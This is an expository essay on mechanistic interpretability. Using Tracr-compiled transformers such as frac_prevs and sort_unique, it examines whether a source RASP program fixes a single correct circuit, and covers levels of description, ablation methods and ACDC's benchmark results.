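# Ambiguity of ground truth in transformers built from a known program

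## Background: how a program becomes a transformer

A compiled transformer is a neural network of the kind that underlies modern language models, but its weights are not learned through training. Instead, a person writes a short program, and a compiler calculates weights that make the network carry it out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations, use compiled transformers to test their methods because they can check an explanation against the source program. Ordinary trained networks have no such record of how they work. It is hard to tell whether the program determines a single correct explanation, largely because of how the compiler builds the weights.

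### What a layer does

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments in a language model, single letters in the examples below) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

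A transformer alternates two types of layer. One of them, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a function σ that in the simplest version sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix: MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has one or more heads, which run in parallel. For every pair of positions, a head computes a score from the two vectors using a matrix called W_QK, which determines where the head takes information from. Softmax then converts the scores at each receiving position into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the vectors of all positions. It then multiplies the average by a second matrix, W_OV, which determines what information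 the head moves, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position.

Since every layer adds to the same stream, the output of any head or MLP can affect any later one. Researchers therefore draw a transformer as a graph, in which the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers and the edges are the routes through the residual stream from one node to another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out a given task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can also split a head into its parts, use single neurons as nodes, or give each token position its own node.

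### Why researchers want networks they already understand

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands of how they do it. There are many methods for closing this gap, but they disagree. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two automated circuit-finding methods on five language models and six tasks. Of the components that either method picked for a task, only about 23% appeared in both circuits. Circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at about 56%. One method may be wrong, or each may be right about something, and there is no obvious way to tell from the trained network.

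Some methods also produce explanations for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that detected social emotion in a dead fish, includes a small demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The weights were random, so the network had learned nothing about sentiment. A simple classifier trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

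One way to check a new method is to compare its results with circuits that people have already worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues did this for their algorithm, ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose removal barely changes the result. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, ACDC left out two attention heads that the earlier human analysis had included but that were irrelevant on the inputs used. It also found a head that the original investigators added to their circuit only later. A score that counts disagreement with the human analysis as error would have penalised ACDC for these correct choices. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, is motivated by the general problem of how to tell whether a new method is a real improvement.

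Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. The benchmark cases they use in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* start from compiled programs instead.

### RASP

The programs are usually written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP as a way to reason about transformers without handling matrices. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each token. The built-in variables are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from zero. Programs build all other variables from these with two kinds of instruction.

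Elementwise instructions change the value at each position separately. On the input "hello", `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. These instructions correspond roughly to MLP layers, which also process each position separately.

Select-aggregate instructions move information between positions and correspond roughly to attention heads. `select` compares two sequences, called keys and queries, and produces a table of true and false values that records which positions each position draws on. `aggregate` then averages a third sequence over the selected positions. For example, the keys might be 0, 1, 2 and the queries 1, 2, 3, with a key selected when it is smaller than the query. The first position then selects only itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 with this table gives 10, 15, 20.

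RASP programs correspond to transformers closely enough that a program implies a maximum number of layers and heads for its task. RASP also shares some of the transformer's limits. For instance, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler inspired by RASP, can express loops for a transformer variant that repeats its layers. RASP is also useful beyond building artificial test cases. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple RASP programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks by ordinary training.

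### Tracr's six steps

Weiss and colleagues used RASP mainly to think with. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the actual weights of a transformer, and they proposed the resulting networks as ground truth for evaluating interpretability methods. Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

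```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, and an average of ones and zeros is a fraction. (The program has to exclude later tokens itself because attention in this network can look in both directions.)

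According to DeepMind's documentation for Tracr, to compile a program the user must also supply the list of possible tokens, a maximum input length and a name for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, an extra token that every input must start with.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation. In `frac_prevs`, `tokens` feeds `is_x`, `indices` feeds `prevs`, and both of these feed the output.

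2. It works out which values each variable can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. With at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1 and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The procedure errs on the generous side, so the list for a variable sometimes includes values that never occur in practice.

3. It translates each operation into a block of network, without regard to the others. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which often work as lookup tables. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention block, with the selector in W_QK and the aggregation in W_OV.

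4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Blocks that depend on each other must stay in order, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Finding the smallest network that meets both conditions is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb: it bounds each block's layer by the longest path from the input, then merges layers where blocks can run in parallel. The resulting network is correct but often has more layers than it needs, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also observes.

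5. It lays out the residual stream. Every variable gets dimensions of its own, at right angles to all the others, and keeps them through the whole network even if a single layer uses them. This is wasteful, and Lindner and colleagues also experimented with compressing the stream.

6. It writes out the weight matrices in the form that a standard transformer expects, though without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real transformers include.

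A variable's encoding determines how many dimensions it needs. By default, Tracr uses a categorical encoding, with one dimension for each possible value and a 1 in the dimension of the current value. A numerical encoding stores the value as a magnitude in a single dimension. `is_x` has to be numerical here because the program averages it.

### frac_prevs on the input x a c x

Lindner and colleagues compile the program for a vocabulary of a, b, c and x. The network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Six encode the token (the four letters, BOS and a padding token), five encode the position, and one, named `one`, always holds 1, which later layers use as a constant. These twelve carry the input, and the other two, which hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero. The selector `prevs` has no dimension because it exists only in the weights of an attention head.

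The transformer has four layers, although the program needs only two. The program needs an MLP to compute `is_x` and then an attention head to compute `frac_prevs`, but this architecture always starts with an attention layer and ends with an MLP. Tracr therefore adds a first attention layer and a last MLP that do nothing. The forward pass on the input x a c x, with BOS in front, goes like this.

Attn 1 is a no-op that leaves the stream unchanged. MLP 1 carries out the first line of the program and writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both positions that hold an "x". Attn 2 carries out the second and third lines together and writes the fractions into the `frac_prevs` dimension. MLP 2 is another no-op. The network's final step reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

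| Dimensions | Filled by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token (6) | input | x | a | c | x |
| position (5) | input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `one` (1) | input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` (1) | MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` (1) | Attn 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Attn 2 has to produce exact averages from a softmax. Tracr gives every selected token a score of 1 and every other token 0, then multiplies all the scores by 100. At the position of c, the first three tokens score 100 and the final x scores 0. Softmax gives each of the first three a third of the weight and the last about 10⁻⁴⁴. Averaging the first three tokens' values, 1, 0 and 0, gives the 1/3 in the table.

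Tracr uses BOS to handle a RASP selector that selects nothing, which never happens in this program. Softmax weights always sum to one, so the head must attend to some token even then. Tracr gives BOS half the score of a selected token, so BOS takes all the weight when no other token is selected and practically none otherwise. The head computes that score from the `one` dimension and the BOS dimension, neither of which appears in the three lines of code.

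### Removing a component

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something that lacks the original information and seeing what happens to the network's answer. A convenient example is ablating MLP 1 and checking the network's answer at the last position, where the correct answer is 1/2.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, so `is_x` is 0 everywhere and the answer becomes 0. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. If a, b, c and x are equally common in those inputs, the average of `is_x` is 1/4, and so is the answer. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another input. If that input is a x x x, `is_x` is 0, 1, 1, 1 and the answer becomes 3/4.

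All three show that MLP 1 matters, but they change the network in different ways. Li and Subramani call zero arbitrary and see no reason to expect it to be neutral. The mean can be even odder. Here it is 1/4, which MLP 1 never produces. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, partly because of an earlier argument that zeros and means push a network into states it would not otherwise reach.

The `frac_prevs` network has also been a test case for ACDC. It has four layers, two of them idle, and fourteen dimensions. If someone who has never seen the three lines of code runs a method like ACDC on the network's weights, what should the method return?

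## What the source program settles, and at what level of description

The obvious answer is that the method should return the program, or at least the two layers that carry the program out. Someone wrote three lines of code and Tracr turned them into weights, so the three lines must be what the network does. Anyone who treats a compiled transformer as a test case with a known solution leans on some version of this reasoning. Written out, it goes like this:

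1. A compiler built the network's weights from program P.
2. Therefore the network runs P.
3. Therefore a method that returns anything other than P is wrong.

Lindner and colleagues never put it so baldly, but their case for Tracr contains the best support for it.

### The argument from construction

Step 2 rests on the network's intermediate values as well as its outputs. Tracr reserves dimensions for every variable, so the program's intermediate values appear inside the network, and later blocks depend on them. For example, on the input x a c x, `is_x` holds 1, 0, 0, 1. If a researcher changes the second value to 1 in the residual stream after MLP 1, as if the "a" were an "x", the network's outputs change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. Making the same change to `is_x` while working through the program by hand gives the same four fractions, which matching outputs alone would not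 guarantee.

The other references are also weaker. Reverse-engineering circuits from trained models takes a great deal of labour, and Lindner and colleagues point out that the results can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis. Their example is the "induction head" account of how models learn from their context, which later researchers had to amend even for small attention-only networks. Other groups had planted known correlations in training data, for instance between an image's label and its background, but this fixes only part of what the trained network does. With Tracr, a person can read the whole program. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability without such cases to inventing a microscope lens and never being able to point it at a familiar shape.

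They also call a good result on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", because compiled networks will always be simpler than trained ones. Tracr also gives every variable its own axes, so a tool could succeed just by looking at which single dimension changes. They note that a method might also fail on compiled networks because it relies on something that only trained networks have. If so, even "minimum bar" slightly overstates the test's value, since a method could fail it and still work on trained networks.

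These qualifications concern how far a result carries over from compiled networks to trained ones. Step 3 also has a logical problem, even for the compiled network, because it requires P to be the only true description of the network, and step 2 ensures only that P is one.

The source program is still useful because it rules out a great many explanations. For example, any explanation of the `frac_prevs` network that makes the output depend on whether a token is an "a" or a "b" is false, however coarse or detailed it is. Lindner and colleagues themselves describe compiled networks as a way to falsify explanations. How many explanations remain depends on what counts as a correct one.

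### Six things "the answer" can mean

| Sense of "the answer" | In the `frac_prevs` network | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | each position gets the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | the program |
| Program text | the three lines of code | whoever wrote them |
| Graph of operations | `tokens` feeds `is_x`, `indices` feeds `prevs`, both feed `frac_prevs` | the program, after the compiler's simplifications |
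| Set of components | MLP 1 and Attn 2 | the program and the compiler |
| Place and encoding of each variable | `is_x` is a single number in its own dimension, present from MLP 1 onwards | the program, its encoding labels and the compiler |
| Weights | every entry of every matrix | all of the above, plus the vocabulary and the maximum length |

Interpretability methods produce different kinds of description, so scoring them all against "the program" means comparing them with different things. ACDC returns components and the connections between them. A probe, which is a classifier trained to predict some variable from a network's activations, gives a location for that variable. A method that decompiles a transformer into RASP gives the text of a program.

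The last column also shows that step 1 is incomplete, because the program is only one of the compiler's inputs. With four letters and five positions, the `frac_prevs` network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. If the same three lines are compiled for the letters x and y and a maximum length of three, the stream has 10 dimensions by the same count. The programmer must also accept or override a label that makes each variable categorical or numerical, which Weiss and colleagues' original RASP does not require. Using a different compiler could change even the list of components, as it would with *ALTA*, which repeats layers.

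Some RASP programs must be changed before Tracr can compile them. Weiss and colleagues wrote a sorting program that handles repeated numbers with a selector that joins several conditions with "and" and "or". Tracr does not support such combinations because real attention heads have no natural counterpart to them. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of each token's position to its value, which makes equal numbers distinct, and then sort as if there were no repeats. The compiler could have rewritten combined selectors automatically, but this would need extra MLP blocks, and its designers wanted to keep the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and attention heads in the network. An evaluator can therefore rely on that match, but has no similar guarantee for elementwise operations.

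### Two texts, one network

Here is `frac_prevs` with an extra step. The new first line gives each letter a number, and the second line checks for "x"'s number.

```
code = number(tokens)      # a is 1, b is 2, c is 3, x is 4
is_x = (code == 4)
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr combines consecutive elementwise operations into one before it builds any weights. `code` and `is_x` are both elementwise, and nothing else uses `code`, so the compiler merges them into a single lookup table that maps "x" to 1 and every other letter to 0. It builds the same table from the original first line. The three-line and four-line programs therefore compile to the same network, and `code` does not appear in it.

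If the correct answer is the program's source text, no method could reliably identify it from the weights alone. A method that returned the three-line version would be right if one author had written the program and wrong if the other had, even though the network is the same in both cases. A fair test of methods therefore can't use the source text as the standard.

Tracr ignores any line of the source program that the output doesn't depend on. DeepMind's documentation for the compiler gives the example of a program that reverses a sequence. The user compiles it by passing in a single variable, `reverse`, which is the program's last line, and Tracr works backwards through everything that variable depends on. If the program also had a line that counted the vowels, and `reverse` did not use the count, Tracr would never reach that line. The weights would be the same with or without it, so a method's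 failure to find the vowel counter would not be an error.

The lines of code that survive compilation do not always become separate components. `select` and `aggregate` share one attention head. Tracr can also put elementwise operations that do not depend on each other in the same layer, where it fuses them into one MLP. If `frac_prevs` also tracked the letter "a", MLP 1 could compute `is_a` alongside `is_x`. A circuit with whole MLPs as its nodes would then have one node for two lines of code, and ablating the entire layer could not separate them. A researcher would have to split the layer into neurons to see that it computes both.

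### One function, several networks

The relation is just as loose in the other direction. The fraction of tokens that are "x" equals one minus the fraction that are not, so this program always gives the same output as `frac_prevs`:

```
not_x = (tokens != "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_not_x = aggregate(prevs, not_x)
result = 1 - frac_not_x
```

By Tracr's rules it needs the same four layers as before but a residual stream of 15 dimensions instead of 14. On the input x a c x, the layers write the following:

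| Layer | Original program | Complement program |
|---|---|---|
| Attn 1 | nothing | nothing |
| MLP 1 | `is_x`: 1, 0, 0, 1 | `not_x`: 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Attn 2 | `frac_prevs`: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | `frac_not_x`: 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | `result`: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

MLP 2 is idle in the original network. In the complement network it does the final subtraction, and setting its output to zero makes the answer 0 on every input. So the function alone does not determine which components matter. A method that returned "the fraction of tokens that are x" for both networks would correctly describe what they compute but miss the difference in how they compute it.

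The table makes the difference between them look clearer than it is. If we read 0 in the `not_x` dimension as "this is an x" and 1 as "this is not", the complement network contains `is_x`. It also passes the earlier check, because changing the `not_x` value of the "a" from 1 to 0, so that it counts as an "x", makes the final answers 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, as in the original program. Whether the complement network runs `frac_prevs` with its variable inverted or runs a different program depends on whether an explanation may translate between encodings.

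*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that re-expressing an internal variable in other coordinates, and adjusting the functions around it to match, gives a new description that fits the network's behaviour equally well. Adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output has the same effect.

In a larger example from the same paper, six hand-written RASP programs compute the same function: whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list, in ascending or descending order, and compare the result with the expected sequence. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include every number. For each program, the researchers made 100 networks with different architectures and weights, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy.

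They then measured how similar the networks are internally, using a score called congruity. To compute it, they made copies of a network, changing only parts that do not affect its behaviour, and checked whether the copies' activations resemble the original's more closely than they resemble those of a network from another group. Two activation patterns count as similar if a linear map turns one into the other. A score of 1 means that the two groups cannot be distinguished by this similarity, and 0 means that they always can. Networks built from the same program scored high. The average was 0.01 between sorting programs and counting programs, a nearly complete separation, and 0.43 among the four sorting programs.

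That middling figure is a problem for anyone who wants a single right answer. Describing all four networks as "sort the list, then compare" leaves something out, since they do differ, but it would be odd to call the description false. An evaluator would have to decide whether an ascending and a descending sort are the same algorithm before marking anything, and the score can't settle that because it compares activations.

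### selector_width at three levels

The level of description causes trouble even with one program and one network. Lindner and colleagues use a second main example, `sort_unique`, which sorts a list of numbers that are all different:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
result = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

(Their own listing spreads the same steps over four lines and compares the tokens with `<=`, but their description counts only the smaller numbers, and this is what makes the positions come out right when they start from zero.)

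If two numbers in the list are smaller than a given number, that number belongs in position 2. `selector_width` gets this count by returning, for each position, the number of positions that the selector picks out. The second line then moves every number to its place.

A single attention head cannot count directly, because it only takes averages. Tracr gets the count out of an average with the help of the BOS token. For this head it gives BOS the same score as a selected token, so that each position always attends to BOS as well as to the w tokens that are smaller. The head averages a quantity that is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else. With w + 1 tokens sharing the attention equally, the average is x = 1/(1 + w). The MLP that follows turns this back into the count, w = 1/x − 1. On the list 3, 1, 2 it works out like this:

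| Token | 3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tokens in the list | 1 and 2 | none | 1 |
| Attn 1 writes x | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| MLP 1 writes `target_pos` | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attn 2 puts the token in position | 2 | 0 | 1 |

MLP 1 also removes what the head wrote at the BOS position, a step that appears in no line of the program, and MLP 2 does nothing.

There are three ways to describe the counting step. In Tracr's version of RASP, it is a single primitive operation. In the network, it is an attention layer followed by an MLP, with x in between. In pure RASP, it is several steps, since Weiss and colleagues showed how to build `selector_width` from other RASP operations, as Lindner and colleagues mention.

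Which of these descriptions should a method return? The single operation, `selector_width`, is correct and is what the author wrote, but it leaves out x, which has its own dimension in the residual stream. Someone who ablates Attn 1 and MLP 1 separately will find that each is necessary and will reasonably want to know what each one does. The network-level description explains this, but it also includes something the author may never have thought about and could not have written, because RASP programs cannot access the BOS token.

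Unlike the other versions, the pure RASP version is wrong as an account of this network, because without BOS it has to compute the count differently from how the weights do. It is still a correct definition of the operation, and a program that used it would sort every list correctly. A method could therefore return a valid program in RASP, the source language, that gives the right output on every input and still misdescribes the mechanism.

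The mismatch also affects where a variable is. Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled networks to test probes, since the compiler's labels show which dimensions hold which variable. By those labels, `target_pos` first appears after MLP 1. But every count gives a different x, so a simple linear classifier can read the count from the stream one layer earlier, after Attn 1. Similarly, in `frac_prevs`, the token dimension for "x" has the same values as `is_x`, 1 wherever the input is an "x" and 0 elsewhere, so a probe finds `is_x` before the first layer has run.

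The probe's result is correct about where the information is available but wrong about where the program's variable is. To show this, a researcher can change the token dimension after MLP 1 has run. The answer stays the same because Attn 2 takes its values only from the dimension reserved for `is_x`. The question "Where is `is_x`?" could refer to either location, and the program's text does not distinguish them.

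The source program can also be described at levels above `selector_width`. The reversing program in DeepMind's documentation uses the length of the input, but according to a comment there, `length` is not a primitive in this implementation, a choice made by whoever wrote the library. The user defines it as the `selector_width` of a selector that is true everywhere. On the list 1, 2, 3, the head therefore writes 1/4 at every position and the MLP converts it to 3. This pair of layers can be described as computing "the length" or as counting all selected positions.

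Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, study when a simple model correctly summarises a detailed one. In their view, researchers have not agreed on which of several closely related notions suits which situation. They propose a stricter notion than usual, under which each part of the simple model must correspond to a definite arrangement of parts in the detailed one. In this example, `selector_width` corresponds to Attn 1 followed by MLP 1, so the one-step and two-step descriptions are both right, and one is an expansion of the other. The pure RASP version would need a place in the network for each of its intermediate results, but the network has only x between the selector and the count. The requirement therefore distinguishes a false description from one that is merely coarser, but it does not determine whether to use the one-step or the two-step description.

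### Two explanations that are always true

The coarsest description has a single step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls this the trivial causal model. A causal model there is a list of variables, each computed by some function from the input and the earlier variables. The trivial model's only variable is the output, and its only function is the one the whole network computes.

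A table could describe the input-output behavior of `frac_prevs`. With four letters and up to five positions, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 possible inputs, and the table would list the right answers for each. Every row would be true of the network, but also of the complement network and any other network that computes the same function, so the table explains nothing about how the network works.

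The most detailed possible description is the network itself, with each neuron as a variable and each function as a basic arithmetical operation. For a language model, that means around a billion variables, according to the paper. This description is accurate because it leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help anyone who finds the weights puzzling. It also draws unwanted distinctions, since the 14-dimensional and 10-dimensional `frac_prevs` networks would have different explanations although they come from the same three lines of code.

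The paper has a way to measure where an explanation lies between these extremes. It calls a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation fits it, and it defines an explanation's "interpretive compression" as the greatest distance between any two of its implementations:

κ(A) = sup d(F, F′), over all implementations F and F′ of A.

Here d measures how far apart two networks' internal values are. When the network is its own explanation and each part may stand only for itself, there is only one implementation and κ is zero. When the explanation is the trivial model and any activations may stand for its variable, every network that computes the function is an implementation and κ is at its maximum. The κ for the three lines of `frac_prevs` is somewhere in between. A more compressed explanation is simpler but fits more networks, and κ does not determine how much compression is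 correct.

This is a problem for step 3, which would count the table and the full set of weights as wrong because neither is the program, even though both are true. An evaluator is surely still right to reject them. The reason must be that they are the wrong kind of answer, so the evaluator needs some standard besides truth.

### Fixing the level in advance

The natural reply is that the evaluator should set that standard beforehand. An examiner can ask for an answer to two decimal places without making the answer ambiguous. An evaluator could likewise require an answer to list attention heads and MLPs and name the variable that each one writes. This would rule out the trivial model, which lists no components, and the raw weights, which include no variable names. It would also resolve the problem with `selector_width`, since the answer must have separate entries for Attn 1 and MLP 1.

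This is a good reply, and it has theoretical support. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* separates an "algorithm", which is supposed to be independent of any level of description, from an "interpretation", which depends on a chosen level. It argues that the level-free notion leads to pathological definitions of when two explanations are the same. If that is right, the question of which algorithm a network runs has no sensible answer until a level is specified. In the paper's experiments, the researchers set the level through their choice of interventions. When they decide which changes to a network count as harmless, they also decide which networks count as sharing an interpretation.

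For compiled transformers, a natural level of description is Craft, the intermediate form into which Tracr translates a RASP program before producing weights. Lindner and colleagues liken Craft to the assembly language that lies between ordinary code and machine code. It describes the network as a set of blocks that read from and write to labelled dimensions. It includes x, which the RASP program lacks, but not `code`, which the compiler has merged away. If anything here counts as ground truth, Craft is a better candidate than the source program, because it records what the compiler built. Step 2 is almost beyond dispute if it means "the network runs what Craft describes".

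Step 3 still needs support. The evaluator still chooses the level of description, and a method can score badly because it works at another level. The probe that finds the count after Attn 1 would score lower under a Craft-based standard, though its finding is true. This matters less if the evaluator publishes the standard and reads the scores as the fraction of answers that match at this level than if someone reads them as a ranking of methods by accuracy.

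Fixing the level of description also doesn't determine what counts as the same variable. A method might describe MLP 1 of the complement network as writing `is_x` with the values reversed. This description names the right component and dimension, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the value. Whether the method has found `not_x` depends on which translations between encodings the evaluator allows. If the rule is too strict, answers that differ from the reference only in notation will fail. Allowing any translation would be worse, because explanations that have little to do with the network would pass.

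Craft also leaves out idle layers. For `frac_prevs`, it lists only two blocks, one that computes `is_x` and one that computes the fraction. The finished network has two more layers, Attn 1 and MLP 2, and anyone who starts from the weights has to work out that they do nothing.

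## Unused and constant parts, and how the method of removal changes the correct circuit

Nobody would want a method to return the two idle layers in `frac_prevs`, but other parts of a compiled network are harder to classify. Some carry information that no later layer uses, some hold the same value on every input, and some handle situations that never occur. Whether these parts belong in the correct circuit can depend on how a researcher removes them. For this reason, two research groups used different correct circuits for the same compiled network.

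### Parts that may not belong in the answer

The idle layers, Attn 1 and MLP 2 in `frac_prevs`, each add a vector of zeros to the residual stream.

The dimension for the letter "a" holds a 1 wherever the input has an "a". Once MLP 1 has computed `is_x` from the tokens, no layer uses this dimension again, although the 1 stays in the residual stream to the end. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress the 14 dimensions into eight, and it discarded the dimensions for a, b and c, which the task does not need.

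Constants are more troublesome. The `one` dimension and the BOS token are the same on every input, and Attn 2 uses them only for its fallback when a position selects nothing. In `frac_prevs`, every position selects itself, so BOS gets at most about 10⁻²² of the attention. But in `sort_unique`, the first head cannot count without BOS.

The position dimensions are also constant across inputs, although they differ between tokens within an input. The third token, for example, has the same position values in every input.

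Tracr's lists of possible values can include values that never occur, which can also leave lookup tables with entries that no input reaches. In `sort_unique` with at most three tokens, such a list of counts would run from 0 to 3. A token is never smaller than itself, so no token has three smaller ones, and the entry for 3 would never be used.

### Three senses of "inert"

It is natural to call all of these parts inert, but the word can mean at least three things.

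A part is *disconnected* if every weight leading out of it is zero. Anyone can check this by reading the weights, without running the network.

A part is *task-inert* if replacing its value on one task input with its value on any other never changes the network's output. Let c(x) be the part's normal value on input x, F(x) the network's normal output, and F(x; c ← v) the output after a researcher sets the part to v. A task-inert part satisfies F(x; c ← c(x′)) = F(x) for all task inputs x and x′.

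A part c is *fully inert* if F(x; c ← v) = F(x) for every value v, including values that c never takes on its own.

Every fully inert part is also task-inert, but the reverse is not true. Zero ablation tests only v = 0, a value the part may never take. The table shows how five parts respond when all the task's inputs have the same length.

| Part | Weights lead out of it | Swap from another input | Set to zero | Set to some other value |
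|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" dimension after MLP 1, `frac_prevs` | no | no change | no change | no change |
| output of Attn 1, `frac_prevs` | no | no change | no change | can change the answer |
| `one`, as read by Attn 2, `frac_prevs` | yes | no change | no change | can change the answer |
| positions, as read by Attn 2, `frac_prevs` | yes | no change | changes the answer | can change the answer |
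| `one`, as read by Attn 1, `sort_unique` | yes | no change | changes the answer | can change the answer |

Only the "a" dimension is inert in every sense. (Even that dimension is not always harmless, since a test that searches for a program's variables anywhere in the activations may use dimensions that the network ignores.) The idle layer is disconnected because its output weights are zero, but a researcher who overwrites its output bypasses those weights. If the researcher makes Attn 1 write a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at an "a", the network counts that "a" as an "x".

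Changing the `one` dimension affects the two programs differently. In `frac_prevs`, setting it to zero before Attn 2 lowers the BOS score from 50 to 0, but the selected tokens still score 100, so the output doesn't visibly change. Setting it to 3 raises the BOS score to 150. BOS then receives all the attention, and the output is 0 everywhere. In `sort_unique`, even setting it to zero causes errors. On the list 3, 1, 2, the first head should write 1/3, 1 and 1/2. With `one` set to zero, it writes 0, 1/4 and 0, and the counts are wrong. No resampling experiment would reveal this dependence, because `one` is 1 on every input.

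Whether a part is task-inert also depends on which inputs belong to the task. `sort_unique` is meant for lists without repeats, where every position receives exactly one token and the second head never falls back on BOS. On the list 2, 1, 2, both 2s have one smaller token, so both are assigned to position 1. No token is assigned to position 2, so the head there attends to BOS. The fallback is therefore inert only if the task excludes repeats, although the weights are the same either way.

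Evaluators differ on which parts belong to the correct circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses something close to the disconnected sense, in which a head's query, key or value part belongs to the circuit if it writes something other than zero to the residual stream. The paper's method scored perfectly on four Tracr programs, but the test favored it because the contrasting examples already encoded the distinction it had to find. The researchers created those examples by adding noise to the parts whose weight matrices were all zeros and zeroing the rest. They acknowledge that the task was relatively simple.

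Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, left the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) position out of their evaluation and pruned any layer whose only active neuron was active at that position. Their method then recovered every neuron of the compiled circuits for copying, reversing and swapping. This is a reasonable definition of the correct circuit, but it removes components that the compiler added on purpose. A method that reported a BOS-only layer would be penalized even though the compiled weights do contain that layer.

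### ACDC on two compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, the algorithm that deletes connections one at a time, on two Tracr models. One was the `frac_prevs` network, which they call xproportion, and the other reverses a list. Their reference circuits have 10 edges for xproportion and 15 for reversal. These counts depend partly on how one draws the graph, since theirs has separate nodes for each head's query, key and value inputs.

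"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with two older methods adapted to the same task. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to find which components can be switched off. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps those with the highest scores.

Each method has a setting that controls the size of its circuit. The researchers varied this setting and recorded, for each circuit, the share of reference edges it contained and the share of other edges it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 if some setting returns the reference exactly. The researchers drew the curve pessimistically between measured points, so an area far below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a method did worse than guessing.

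| Method | Replacement value | xproportion | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | from another input | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| ACDC | zero | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | from another input | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| Subnetwork probing | zero | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| Head importance scoring | from another input | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| Head importance scoring | zero | 0.679 | 0.577 |

When removed activations were replaced with zeros, ACDC found both circuits exactly at any threshold above zero. It did poorly on both when they were replaced with activations from other inputs, the method Conmy and colleagues generally prefer. They took the poor results as evidence that ACDC is not robust and can fail at some settings. Under this interpretation, the reference circuits are correct and ACDC sometimes fails to find them.

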